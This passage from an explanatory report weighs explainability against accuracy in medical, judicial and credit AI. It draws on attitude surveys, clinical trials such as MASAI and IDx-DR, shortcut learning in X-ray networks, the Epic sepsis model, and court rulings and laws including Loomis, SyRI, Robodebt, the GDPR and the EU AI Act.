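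This ranking does not show that doctors would accept worse advice in exchange for an explanation. The two statements about accuracy set a standard of perfection, which doctors do not expect of human colleagues either. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would accept a program that performed as well as a human expert if it could also explain its advice and was easy to work with. They predicted that doctors would reject a dogmatic program however accurate it was, but they did not ask doctors in the questionnaire to choose between accuracy and explanation. The sample was also unusual, because 85 of the 146 doctors had signed up for a course on medical computing and the other 61 were the minority who replied out of 149 doctors connected with Stanford.

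Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked 2,475 people about the interpretability and accuracy of AI in seven studies, reported in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. In the first study, 170 Americans rated how important it was that an AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that decided by itself and AI that only advised a person. Samples chosen to represent the American and British populations gave average ratings of about 3.7 across all uses.

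People's preference changed when the researchers made them choose between accuracy and explainability. In the largest study, 1,344 Americans moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities. The decisions included allocating vaccines, sending rescuers after a hurricane and hiring staff. On average, people leaned towards accuracy. They leaned slightly further when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions in which they had rated explanations most important.

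The slider makes this preference hard to apply to real models. Few people would want an AI that was "not at all accurate" to allocate vaccines, however well it could explain its choices. A hospital is more likely to choose between models with sensitivities of 90% and 87%, and Nussberger and colleagues did not ask about a difference that small. They also acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made accuracy seem more valuable.

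### Citizens' juries and hospital patients

Two British citizens' juries had longer to consider the choice. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on juries of 18 people each that met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. The jurors resembled the English population in age, sex and several other respects. Over five days they questioned expert witnesses, discussed four scenarios and voted in private. To decide whether an explanation was worth a loss of accuracy, they chose among three systems for each scenario:

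| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | Almost no explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons explain much of the difference. They thought that an accurate stroke diagnosis would save lives, and that patients rarely ask how a doctor reached one. In recruitment, they did not believe there was always one best candidate, and wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. In criminal justice, they doubted that AI could judge whether someone would reoffend, and thought an explanation could help an offender change and let people challenge biased decisions. These reasons are close to Vredenburgh's for a right to explanation, and the votes fit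 her distinction between diagnosing a patient and judging whether someone has met a rule.

The kidney vote fits the philosophical arguments less well. Babic and colleagues recommended interpretable models for allocating scarce treatment, and donor organs are scarce, but 33 of the 36 jurors chose the system with almost no explanation. One group compared a match to a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". That comparison takes the view of a patient who receives a kidney, and a patient who loses one to someone else may have more use for an explanation.

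The choice of witnesses may also have influenced the votes. The jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, but on the other scenarios they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, not rejected applicants or defendants. Thirty-six people are too few to give a precise estimate of public opinion, but a jury can show which considerations people find persuasive once they have had time to learn about a problem.

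A much larger survey found nearly the opposite for medicine. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. One question offered a choice between an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" whose decision path was clearly comprehensible and one with "a higher accuracy" whose path was not. Of the 12,563 patients who answered it, 70.2% chose the comprehensible AI, with shares ranging from 62.8% in Asia to 80.8% in South America.

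The two results may differ more because the groups faced different choices than because they hold different values. Survey respondents were told that both systems were accurate, but not how many extra mistakes they would have to accept for an explanation. The jurors knew that the fully explained system was worse than human experts. Someone could reasonably accept one extra missed stroke in 10,000 patients for an explanation, but refuse one in 20. The survey reached real patients in many countries, but it was a convenience sample, about half of the answers came from radiology departments, and patients had no chance to discuss the question.

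The survey also suggests that many patients want a responsible person as much as an explainable model. When asked who should make a diagnosis, 72.9% of those who answered wanted doctors and AI to work together, with the doctor making the final decision. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about AI that reads heart tracings, clinicians were unsure whether patients wanted explainable AI, but agreed that patients wanted accurate systems and a clinician responsible for the outcome.

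### Why demand and measured benefit differ

People are poor judges of which explanations help them, so they can want explanations that barely improve their accuracy. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists found all three forms of advice about equally helpful, although they diagnosed more accurately with some than with others. In the first apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that seeing a simple model's weights raised people's confidence in it without changing how closely they followed it. Asking doctors whether a heatmap is useful therefore cannot replace testing how accurately they diagnose with it.

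Surveys and experiments also tend to cover different kinds of explanation. In their first study, Nussberger and colleagues told participants that an explainable AI was one whose decisions someone could explain in non-technical terms, so participants were rating explanations they would understand. Jabbour and colleagues tested heatmaps, which leave the clinician to work out what the highlighted areas mean. Clinicians could want the kind of explanation described in the survey and still gain little from heatmaps.

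Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, though the physicians did not have to give up any accuracy for it. The researchers suggest that doctors want to be able to explain a recommendation to patients because doctors are often accountable for the decision. This may be another reason doctors want explanations, since an explanation could help them do this without making the diagnosis more accurate.

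The experiments with clinicians and apartment prices studied people who used a model's advice, but many of the jurors' reasons concerned the people being decided about. An explanation that didn't improve a parole board's first decision could still help a prisoner like Ruth correct a mistake on appeal. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to give some people an explanation of a decision against them, give others only the result, and compare how many in each group got a wrong decision reversed.

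## Trials and field records of opaque models in use

Most of the experiments with doctors used written or archived cases, so nobody's treatment depended on the answers. Hospitals and courts have also tried AI on real patients and defendants. In the best of these trials, researchers measured whether people did better when staff used a model, which is the kind of evidence London asks for. But some models with high published accuracy did much worse when outsiders tested them. If ordinary testing was enough to reveal these faults, they support more testing, but if someone had to look inside the model, they support explanation.

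### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). In Sweden's national screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or to reading supported by the AI system Transpara. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read the mammograms that the system scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas.

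*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
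| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened, did 44% fewer readings and raised almost the same number of false alarms.

The result for interval cancers is less certain. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues set out to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met their target, but the data are also compatible with a rate 18% higher. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the women in the trial, but the trial does not establish that AI reduces missed cancers.

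The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer in the following two years. Many of the rest might have appeared at a later screening, and some might never have harmed anyone. The usual measure of sensitivity counts all 76 as successes. By that measure, radiologists found 338 of 420 cancers with AI (80.5%) and 262 of 355 without it (73.8%). Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Most of the additional cancers were invasive, so early treatment may well have helped some of these women, but the trial cannot yet show how many.

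The MASAI trial is strong evidence that a hospital can use a neural network well without knowing how it produces its scores. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial is not evidence for letting a network decide alone. The trial also used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. Many Swedish regions have since begun to use AI in screening.

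The version in use may not be version 1.7, which the trial tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers. The update looks like an improvement, but it changes which mammograms a second radiologist reads, and the trial did not measure the effects of that change.

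A more recent trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to find women at high risk of breast cancer despite a normal mammogram. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among those who then had an MRI scan. This comparison shows the benefit of scanning the women the AI selected. Researchers would need to compare the AI with a readable rule to find out whether the AI selects women better.

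### A heart warning and an automatic eye test

One trial, described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, did find fewer deaths. Researchers randomly assigned 15,965 hospital patients to ordinary care or to care in which AI analyzed their electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). If the AI predicted a high risk of death, the patient's doctor received a warning. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about one fewer death for every 143 patients. The benefit was mainly among patients with high-risk recordings, as one would expect if the warnings caused it.

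London suggested a similar use for the pneumonia network, finding patients who might need more treatment. The trial tested that use directly, so a hospital has grounds to adopt the warning even if nobody can say which features of the recording produced it.

Unlike with the other two systems, no doctor checks IDx-DR's result before the patient receives it. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye that can cause blindness. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary-care clinics. Clinic staff who had never photographed eyes took the pictures for IDx-DR after four hours of training. Professional photographers also took wider and more detailed pictures, which experts graded without seeing the system's results.

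Of the 819 patients the researchers could fully analyse, 198 had more than mild disease. The system detected 173 of them and cleared 556 of the other 621 patients. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, so a clinic relying on that figure would have expected to miss 3 of every 100 cases but would have missed about 13. Another 40 patients lacked a complete expert grading. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the 75% the trial had to rule out.

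Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, so the alternative for many of these patients is no examination at all. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite studies in which eye specialists detected 33% to 73% of cases when they examined patients directly. The trial's results helped persuade the American regulator to authorise the system in 2018. Its maker, which funded the trial, reports installing it in over 1,000 clinics and accepts legal liability for it by contract, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. But the trial measured whether the system agreed with experts, and did not follow patients to see whether more of them kept their sight.

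IDx-DR is also less opaque than many networks. It has separate detectors for the signs that eye doctors look for, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their outputs. Most of the detectors are neural networks that nobody can read, but a doctor knows what each is meant to find. This helped the researchers interpret why the system raised more false alarms in patients under 65. They suggest that a shiny membrane common in younger eyes can look like fatty deposits. The trial is therefore better evidence for a partly interpretable design than for a completely opaque one.

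### Language models in African clinics

The evidence for language models is weaker, because they have improved medical records more clearly than patients' health. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that reads a clinician's notes and warns of possible mistakes. Penda's earlier tool used decision trees. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), that tool and other efforts to improve care had a large effect, but rules could not cover the variety of cases clinicians saw. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that in 39,849 visits, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

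In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then measured patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Doctors who reviewed 2,000 records gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool.

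The tool may have a small benefit that the trial could not detect. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial around a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. They report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in rarer events such as deaths. The lack of visible harm in this trial therefore does not rule out rare harm. Developers have since released much stronger models than GPT-4o, and the researchers present their result as a benchmark for its time.

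A study in Nigeria suggests why better records might not mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked health workers at two clinics in Kano to write a care plan for each patient, then revise it after reading a language model's advice. A doctor then examined the same patient and, in most cases, compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The advice led health workers to change prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. A model can make a plan fit the notes better even if the notes omit a symptom the health worker missed.

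Health workers in both countries could read the advice, but they were poor at deciding when to follow it. In Nigeria, they accepted about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. In Kenya, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but they thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 284 cases. Requiring a person to approve each recommendation is therefore a weak safeguard unless tests show that the person can recognise the bad ones.

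### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained one of their networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

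The reason was that about 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A program could therefore reach an AUC of 0.86 by ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without examining the lungs. The researchers found that a network could identify the hospital almost perfectly. Heatmaps suggested that it might use the metal markers that staff place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right. The network that Rudin describes, which used the word "portable", comes from the same study.

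*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports a similar fault in networks for detecting COVID-19. Developers had often taken images of infected patients from one collection and images of other patients from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. A network the researchers trained on such data had an AUC above 0.99 on images from the original collections but only about 0.70 on images from elsewhere.

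To find out why, the researchers used heatmaps and a second network that altered images until the first network's output changed. Both methods highlighted text markers at the edges of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders. The heatmaps alone only suggested a cause, but the researchers then moved markers from one image to another and found that this changed the network's output.

In both studies, testing at another hospital revealed a problem and inspection helped to explain it. A developer who knows about the markers can crop them out or collect images differently, instead of guessing why the AUC fell. But DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing elsewhere will not always reveal a shortcut. Suppose hospitals everywhere use portable machines for patients too ill to stand. A network that recognises these machines will appear to detect serious illness at every hospital, and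 will fail only when a hospital starts using the machines for healthier patients. Testers could catch this without inspecting the network if they compared patients X-rayed on the same kind of machine, so inspection is most useful when nobody has thought of the right comparison.

These were research networks, so the studies show how a high score can mislead a hospital but do not record harm to patients. They also do not show that a doctor would have noticed the problem by looking at a heatmap for each patient. The researchers found it by examining many images and running further experiments. In tests by Chapagai and colleagues, individual heatmaps gave little warning of errors.

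### The Epic sepsis model

By 2021, hundreds of American hospitals had adopted a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large supplier of electronic medical records. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

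| | Result |
|---|---|
| AUC reported by Epic | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| AUC at Michigan | 0.63 |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Detected by the model | 843 (33%) |
| Missed by the model | 1,709 (67%) |
| Stays that would have triggered an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Alerts that were correct | 12% |

Staff would have had to respond to about eight alerts for each patient with sepsis, and two-thirds of the patients with sepsis would have triggered none. Different definitions of sepsis and its onset may explain part of the gap between the two AUC figures.

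A later study at the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), excluded scores that the model had produced after doctors began to suspect sepsis. The model's AUC fell from 0.62 to roughly the level of guessing. The model had apparently gained much of its accuracy from signs of what doctors were already doing, such as ordering tests, and an alert that arrives after the doctor has acted does not help the patient, even if it is correct.

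The model in this case, which is often cited as a warning about black boxes, was a form of logistic regression, not a neural network. Like COMPAS, it was opaque because its owner kept the details secret. Publishing these details would have let hospitals see which facts the model used, and a doctor might have questioned any that depended on a colleague's suspicion. But nobody could have worked out from the weights that it would miss 67% of cases. The researchers found this by comparing its scores with patients' records, and they could have tested a neural network of any size the same way. The case therefore supports testing a model independently before a hospital relies on it, but gives only limited support to requiring that models be readable.

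### A risk score for judges

Researchers have run far fewer trials in courts. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, studied the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. This score predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge received the score and a recommendation along with the usual file, and was free to ignore both.

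In 1,891 cases, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There were some signs that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores. It had no significant effect on differences between racial groups. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues later found, in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of cash bail decisions. Following the recommendations automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

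The Public Safety Assessment is a transparent model that uses a published formula to add up points for nine facts, such as age and earlier convictions. The trial therefore tests the effect of giving judges a score, but it cannot show whether an opaque model would do better or whether an explanation would help. It shows that a score's accuracy on past records is a poor guide to its effect in a courtroom. A judge who already knows the defendant's age and record may learn almost nothing from a number based on them.

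### What court records leave out

A score's accuracy is also harder to establish in court than in a hospital. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and jails 300 until trial. A model rates 200 of the 1,000 as dangerous, of whom the judge has jailed 150 and released 50. Police later arrest 30 of those 50 for a new offence, so the model appears to be right for 60% of the people it flags. But nobody knows what the other 150 would have done if released. The model could be right for as few as 30 of the 200 (15%), if none of the 150 would have been arrested, or as many as 180 (90%), if all of them would have been.

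The 60% figure would be a fair estimate if judges had released people at random, but they try to release the safer ones. They also notice things that aren't in the records, such as whether a relative has come to court to offer the defendant a place to live. Two defendants with identical records may therefore differ in ways that led the judge to jail one and release the other.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) partly solved the problem that no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. New York City assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released, used a model to choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, and compared the results. This required outcomes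 only for people whom a judge had released. In a simulation for the whole city, the model could have cut missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people. The model combined many decision trees and was hard to read, so this is some of the best evidence for opaque models in justice. But the evidence comes from past records, and a judge might respond to the model's advice in ways that the simulation did not include. The method also provides no evidence about defendants whom even lenient judges would jail.

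Another problem is that the records count arrests rather than offences. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 released defendants commit an offence in each of two neighbourhoods. Police catch half of the offenders in the first and a quarter in the second, so the records show 100 arrests in one and 50 in the other. A model that learns from these records will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous. If researchers test it against new arrests, it will appear accurate because those records are skewed in the same way.

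More testing of the same kind cannot correct this. A hospital that doubts an X-ray diagnosis can often compare it with a laboratory result, but a court has no similar record of the crimes that police never discovered. Randomisation does not help either, because researchers still have to count arrests in both groups. With a readable score, people can at least see whether it relies on facts that depend heavily on policing, such as earlier arrests for minor offences, and debate removing them.

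### What trials can replace

A hospital deciding whether to use a model can rely on a good trial instead of an explanation of how the model works. The heart-warning trial compared deaths with those under ordinary care, and its result included the effect of doctors' reactions to the warnings. Explaining the network would add little to the evidence that its warnings helped those patients.

The hospital still needs to watch for effects that take longer than a trial to appear. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared the same service before and after, so something else may have caused the decline. But if routine AI use caused it, doctors become less able to catch the model's mistakes the longer they use it, and a trial that ends after a few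 months would not show this.

These trials also leave Rudin's question open, because they compared AI with ordinary care and none included a group of patients whose doctors used the best interpretable model available. In MASAI, Transpara helped radiologists find more cancers, but a model such as MedicalPatchNet, which shows how much each part of an X-ray contributed to its prediction, might have helped them as much. Adding an interpretable-model group would make a trial larger and more expensive, but it is the direct way to measure what a hospital gains by accepting an opaque model.

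Nor can a trial, however well researchers run it, tell a prisoner like Ruth why the board refused to release her.

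## What the law requires in justice, public decisions and credit

The main American and European laws on automated decisions do not ban neural networks, but several require decision-makers to give reasons, and using an accurate model usually does not exempt them. Rystrøm and colleagues note that administrative law in most democracies already requires public bodies to give reasons for decisions with serious consequences. What counts as a reason varies. A judge has to state the grounds for a sentence, a lender has to name the facts that counted against an applicant, and an organisation covered by European data protection law has to describe how it used a person's data. Whether Ruth could find out why the parole board refused her would therefore depend partly on where she lived.

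### A secret score at sentencing

The best-known American case concerns COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from an officer and did not contest a charge of driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. According to the eDiscovery Daily Blog, the court sentenced him to six years in prison after COMPAS rated him a high risk to the community.

Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, for three reasons. The company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, so he could not check that the court had sentenced him on accurate information. The score was based on data about groups, so using it denied him a sentence based on his own case. The score also took his sex into account.

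The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. On secrecy, it reasoned that Loomis had seen the questions and answers in his COMPAS report and could challenge any that were wrong. Being able to correct the answers would be enough for a prisoner like Daniel, whose file contained another man's crime, but it would not help Ruth, whose file was accurate, because seeing the answers does not reveal how much each one counted or why.

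The court also relied on the judge's other reasons for the sentence. The vendor's own account, equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, stresses that the score had not been decisive because independent factors supported it. For future cases, the court set limits:

- A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.
- The score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community.
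- The judge must state other factors that independently support the sentence.

Any report that gives a judge a COMPAS score must also warn that the vendor has used trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the score weighs its factors, and that the score identifies high-risk groups, not individuals. It must also warn that some studies suggest the score rates too many people from minorities as high-risk, that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers did not design it for sentencing.

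Under these limits, the score adds nothing if the other factors would have led to the same sentence, and if it did change the sentence, the defendant cannot find out whether the change was justified. The warnings may not help much, since clinicians in the experiments often followed bad advice even when they saw signs that it was bad. In a concurring opinion reproduced in Cetient's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to put a meaningful process of reasoning about the tool on the record.

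The court let judges consult COMPAS scores even though defendants could not see how the software worked and nobody had validated it on people like them. The scores therefore met neither standard in the wider dispute, explainability or tested accuracy. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the justices knew the state had not tested the software on its own population, so accuracy was not their reason for excusing the secrecy. Loomis took the secrecy question to the US Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

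### Scores for teachers, welfare fraud and debts

In May 2017, a federal court in Texas took secrecy more seriously. Houston's school district used EVAAS, a program that estimated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores, and aimed to remove 85% of the teachers whom the program rated ineffective. The program's maker treated its formulas and code as trade secrets. The court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that the district had calculated their scores correctly.

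This was especially serious because each teacher's EVAAS score depended on the scores of others, so correcting one mistake could change the results for the whole district. This gave officials a reason to leave mistakes alone. The court said that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to stop using it for such decisions, and it did not order the company to publish its method. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

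The Houston and Wisconsin decisions differ partly because of how officials used the scores. A low EVAAS score could itself be the reason for dismissing a teacher, while the Wisconsin court believed the judge had enough reasons for his sentence without COMPAS.

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records such as tax, benefits, work and housing data to flag people who might be committing fraud. Officials used it in poorer neighbourhoods and did not automatically tell people their data had been analysed. They also refused to publish the risk model because fraudsters might adapt to avoid detection. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque and too hard to check to justify the intrusion.

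The state told the court that SyRI did not use deep learning, but the judges could not check this because the state had not shown them the model. They therefore could not determine whether SyRI was technically hard to understand as well as secret.

Australia's Robodebt system, which averaged people's yearly incomes, shows that a decision can be unlawful even when its method is simple. The system lacked a justification because nothing in the law allowed officials to treat the average as what someone had earned in each fortnight. The government's letters did not properly explain the averaging, and people had to disprove the debts with payslips that were sometimes years old.

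In November 2019, the Australian government accepted in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish the debt its Robodebt scheme had claimed from Deanna Amato, a former student. A later judgment found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Rystrøm and colleagues observe that hand-coded systems can diffuse accountability. With Robodebt, that was a more serious problem than understanding the arithmetic.

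None of these four decisions depended on a neural network being impossible to understand. COMPAS and EVAAS were secret, SyRI was secret and possibly complex, and Robodebt's calculation was simple division. Publishing a network's weights might satisfy part of the Houston ruling, because a teacher's expert could rerun the network and confirm the score without understanding how the network produced it, but this would not explain why a good teacher had received a low score.

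### When secrecy is defensible

The owners of COMPAS, EVAAS and SyRI chose to keep them secret, so the courts had to consider whether the owners' reasons were good enough. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) examines the two most common reasons, which are that people will game a system they understand and that competitors will copy it.

They define gaming narrowly, as behaviour that harms society and gets people favourable results they do not deserve. Under this definition, a fraudster who splits one suspicious payment into several small ones is gaming, but Ruth is not if she learns that missed sessions count against her and attends every session next year. An institution that treats both as gaming can use the fear of fraud as a reason to withhold information from honest people.

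Cofone and Strandburg compare institutions to agents who are supposed to act for the public but may put their own interests first. Secrecy can protect a valuable invention, but it can just as easily hide a cheap or biased system. Cofone and Strandburg therefore argue that the decision-maker should not be the one to judge whether secrecy is necessary.

Their first test is the pattern of a system's mistakes, which an institution can publish without revealing how the system works. Suppose a fraud model wrongly accuses 2% of honest claimants in one district and 9% in another. Under their proposal, a difference that large would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure unless the agency could explain it. Disclosure can also happen in stages and vary by audience. A claimant may need to know which facts counted, while a court may need the full design.

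Cofone and Strandburg conclude that secrecy is justified much less often than people assume. Even where there is a real risk of gaming or copying, they think regulators can usually require information about the training data and main design choices. They also say institutions can make useful disclosures about models too complex for anyone to follow.

The test will be harder to apply in criminal justice, because court records leave out many of a model's mistakes. An agency could therefore publish a pattern of errors that looks better than the real one, so a court has good reason to demand more disclosure from the start.

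### A right to know how a decision was made

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people two relevant rights that do not depend on a suspicious pattern of errors. Article 15 lets them ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) describes how such decisions need the person's explicit consent or another basis, such as a contract or a national law. If the basis is consent or a contract, the person can still ask for human intervention and challenge the result.

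The regulation explicitly mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached only in Recital 71, part of the non-binding introductory text that helps courts interpret the law. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubted such a right would be effective, partly because an organisation can avoid the rules by having a person take part in the decision.

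In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the rules on automated decisions harder to avoid. It ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Otherwise, the agency could deny responsibility by saying it only calculated the score, and the lender could do so by saying the score came from someone else.

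The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) followed in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated the customer's credit as inadequate. The customer asked the credit agency how it had reached this result, and the agency said its method was a trade secret.

The court ruled that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

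A full trace of a neural network would therefore fail the test. So would a clear explanation based on the customer's finances if the model had used something else. A counterfactual could pass if the agency checked it by running the model again, but Huang and Grote argue that it might not help the customer dispute the result.

The court ruled that an organisation claiming trade secrecy, as the agency did, must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the secret against the person's rights and decides how much they may see. This resembles Cofone and Strandburg's proposal to vary disclosure by audience.

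Under this test, a credit agency with 99% accuracy has the same duty as one with 70% accuracy, because people use the information to check their data and challenge the decision. But an organisation can meet the duty without giving the person much practical help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale for the point that even an accurate account of what influenced a result is not meaningful if the person cannot use it to object. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its main example, argues for justifiable AI instead of explainable AI. A bank that says a customer's postcode lowered the score has explained the score, but it has not justified using postcodes to judge people.

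Ruth might have a weaker right than the phone customer. A separate EU directive covers the use of personal data by police and by authorities that carry out criminal penalties. It restricts fully automated decisions, but its right of access, unlike the GDPR's, does not include information about the logic involved.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly fills this gap by setting rules for particular uses of AI. In justice, high-risk systems include those that help judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and those that help police or prison authorities judge the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend. Systems that assess eligibility for public benefits or a person's creditworthiness are also high-risk.

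Three articles concern explanation:

- Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the people using it to interpret its output. They must also supply instructions that cover its accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, ways to explain its output.
- Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it. The people in charge must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and ignore or stop it.
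- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if an institution uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them. The institution must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it also covers decisions in which a person used the system's advice. A parole board could not avoid Article 86 by having a member approve each refusal. But "the main elements of the decision" might mean only the board's stated grounds, not how the network calculated Ruth's risk. Courts have not yet settled how much detail the article requires.

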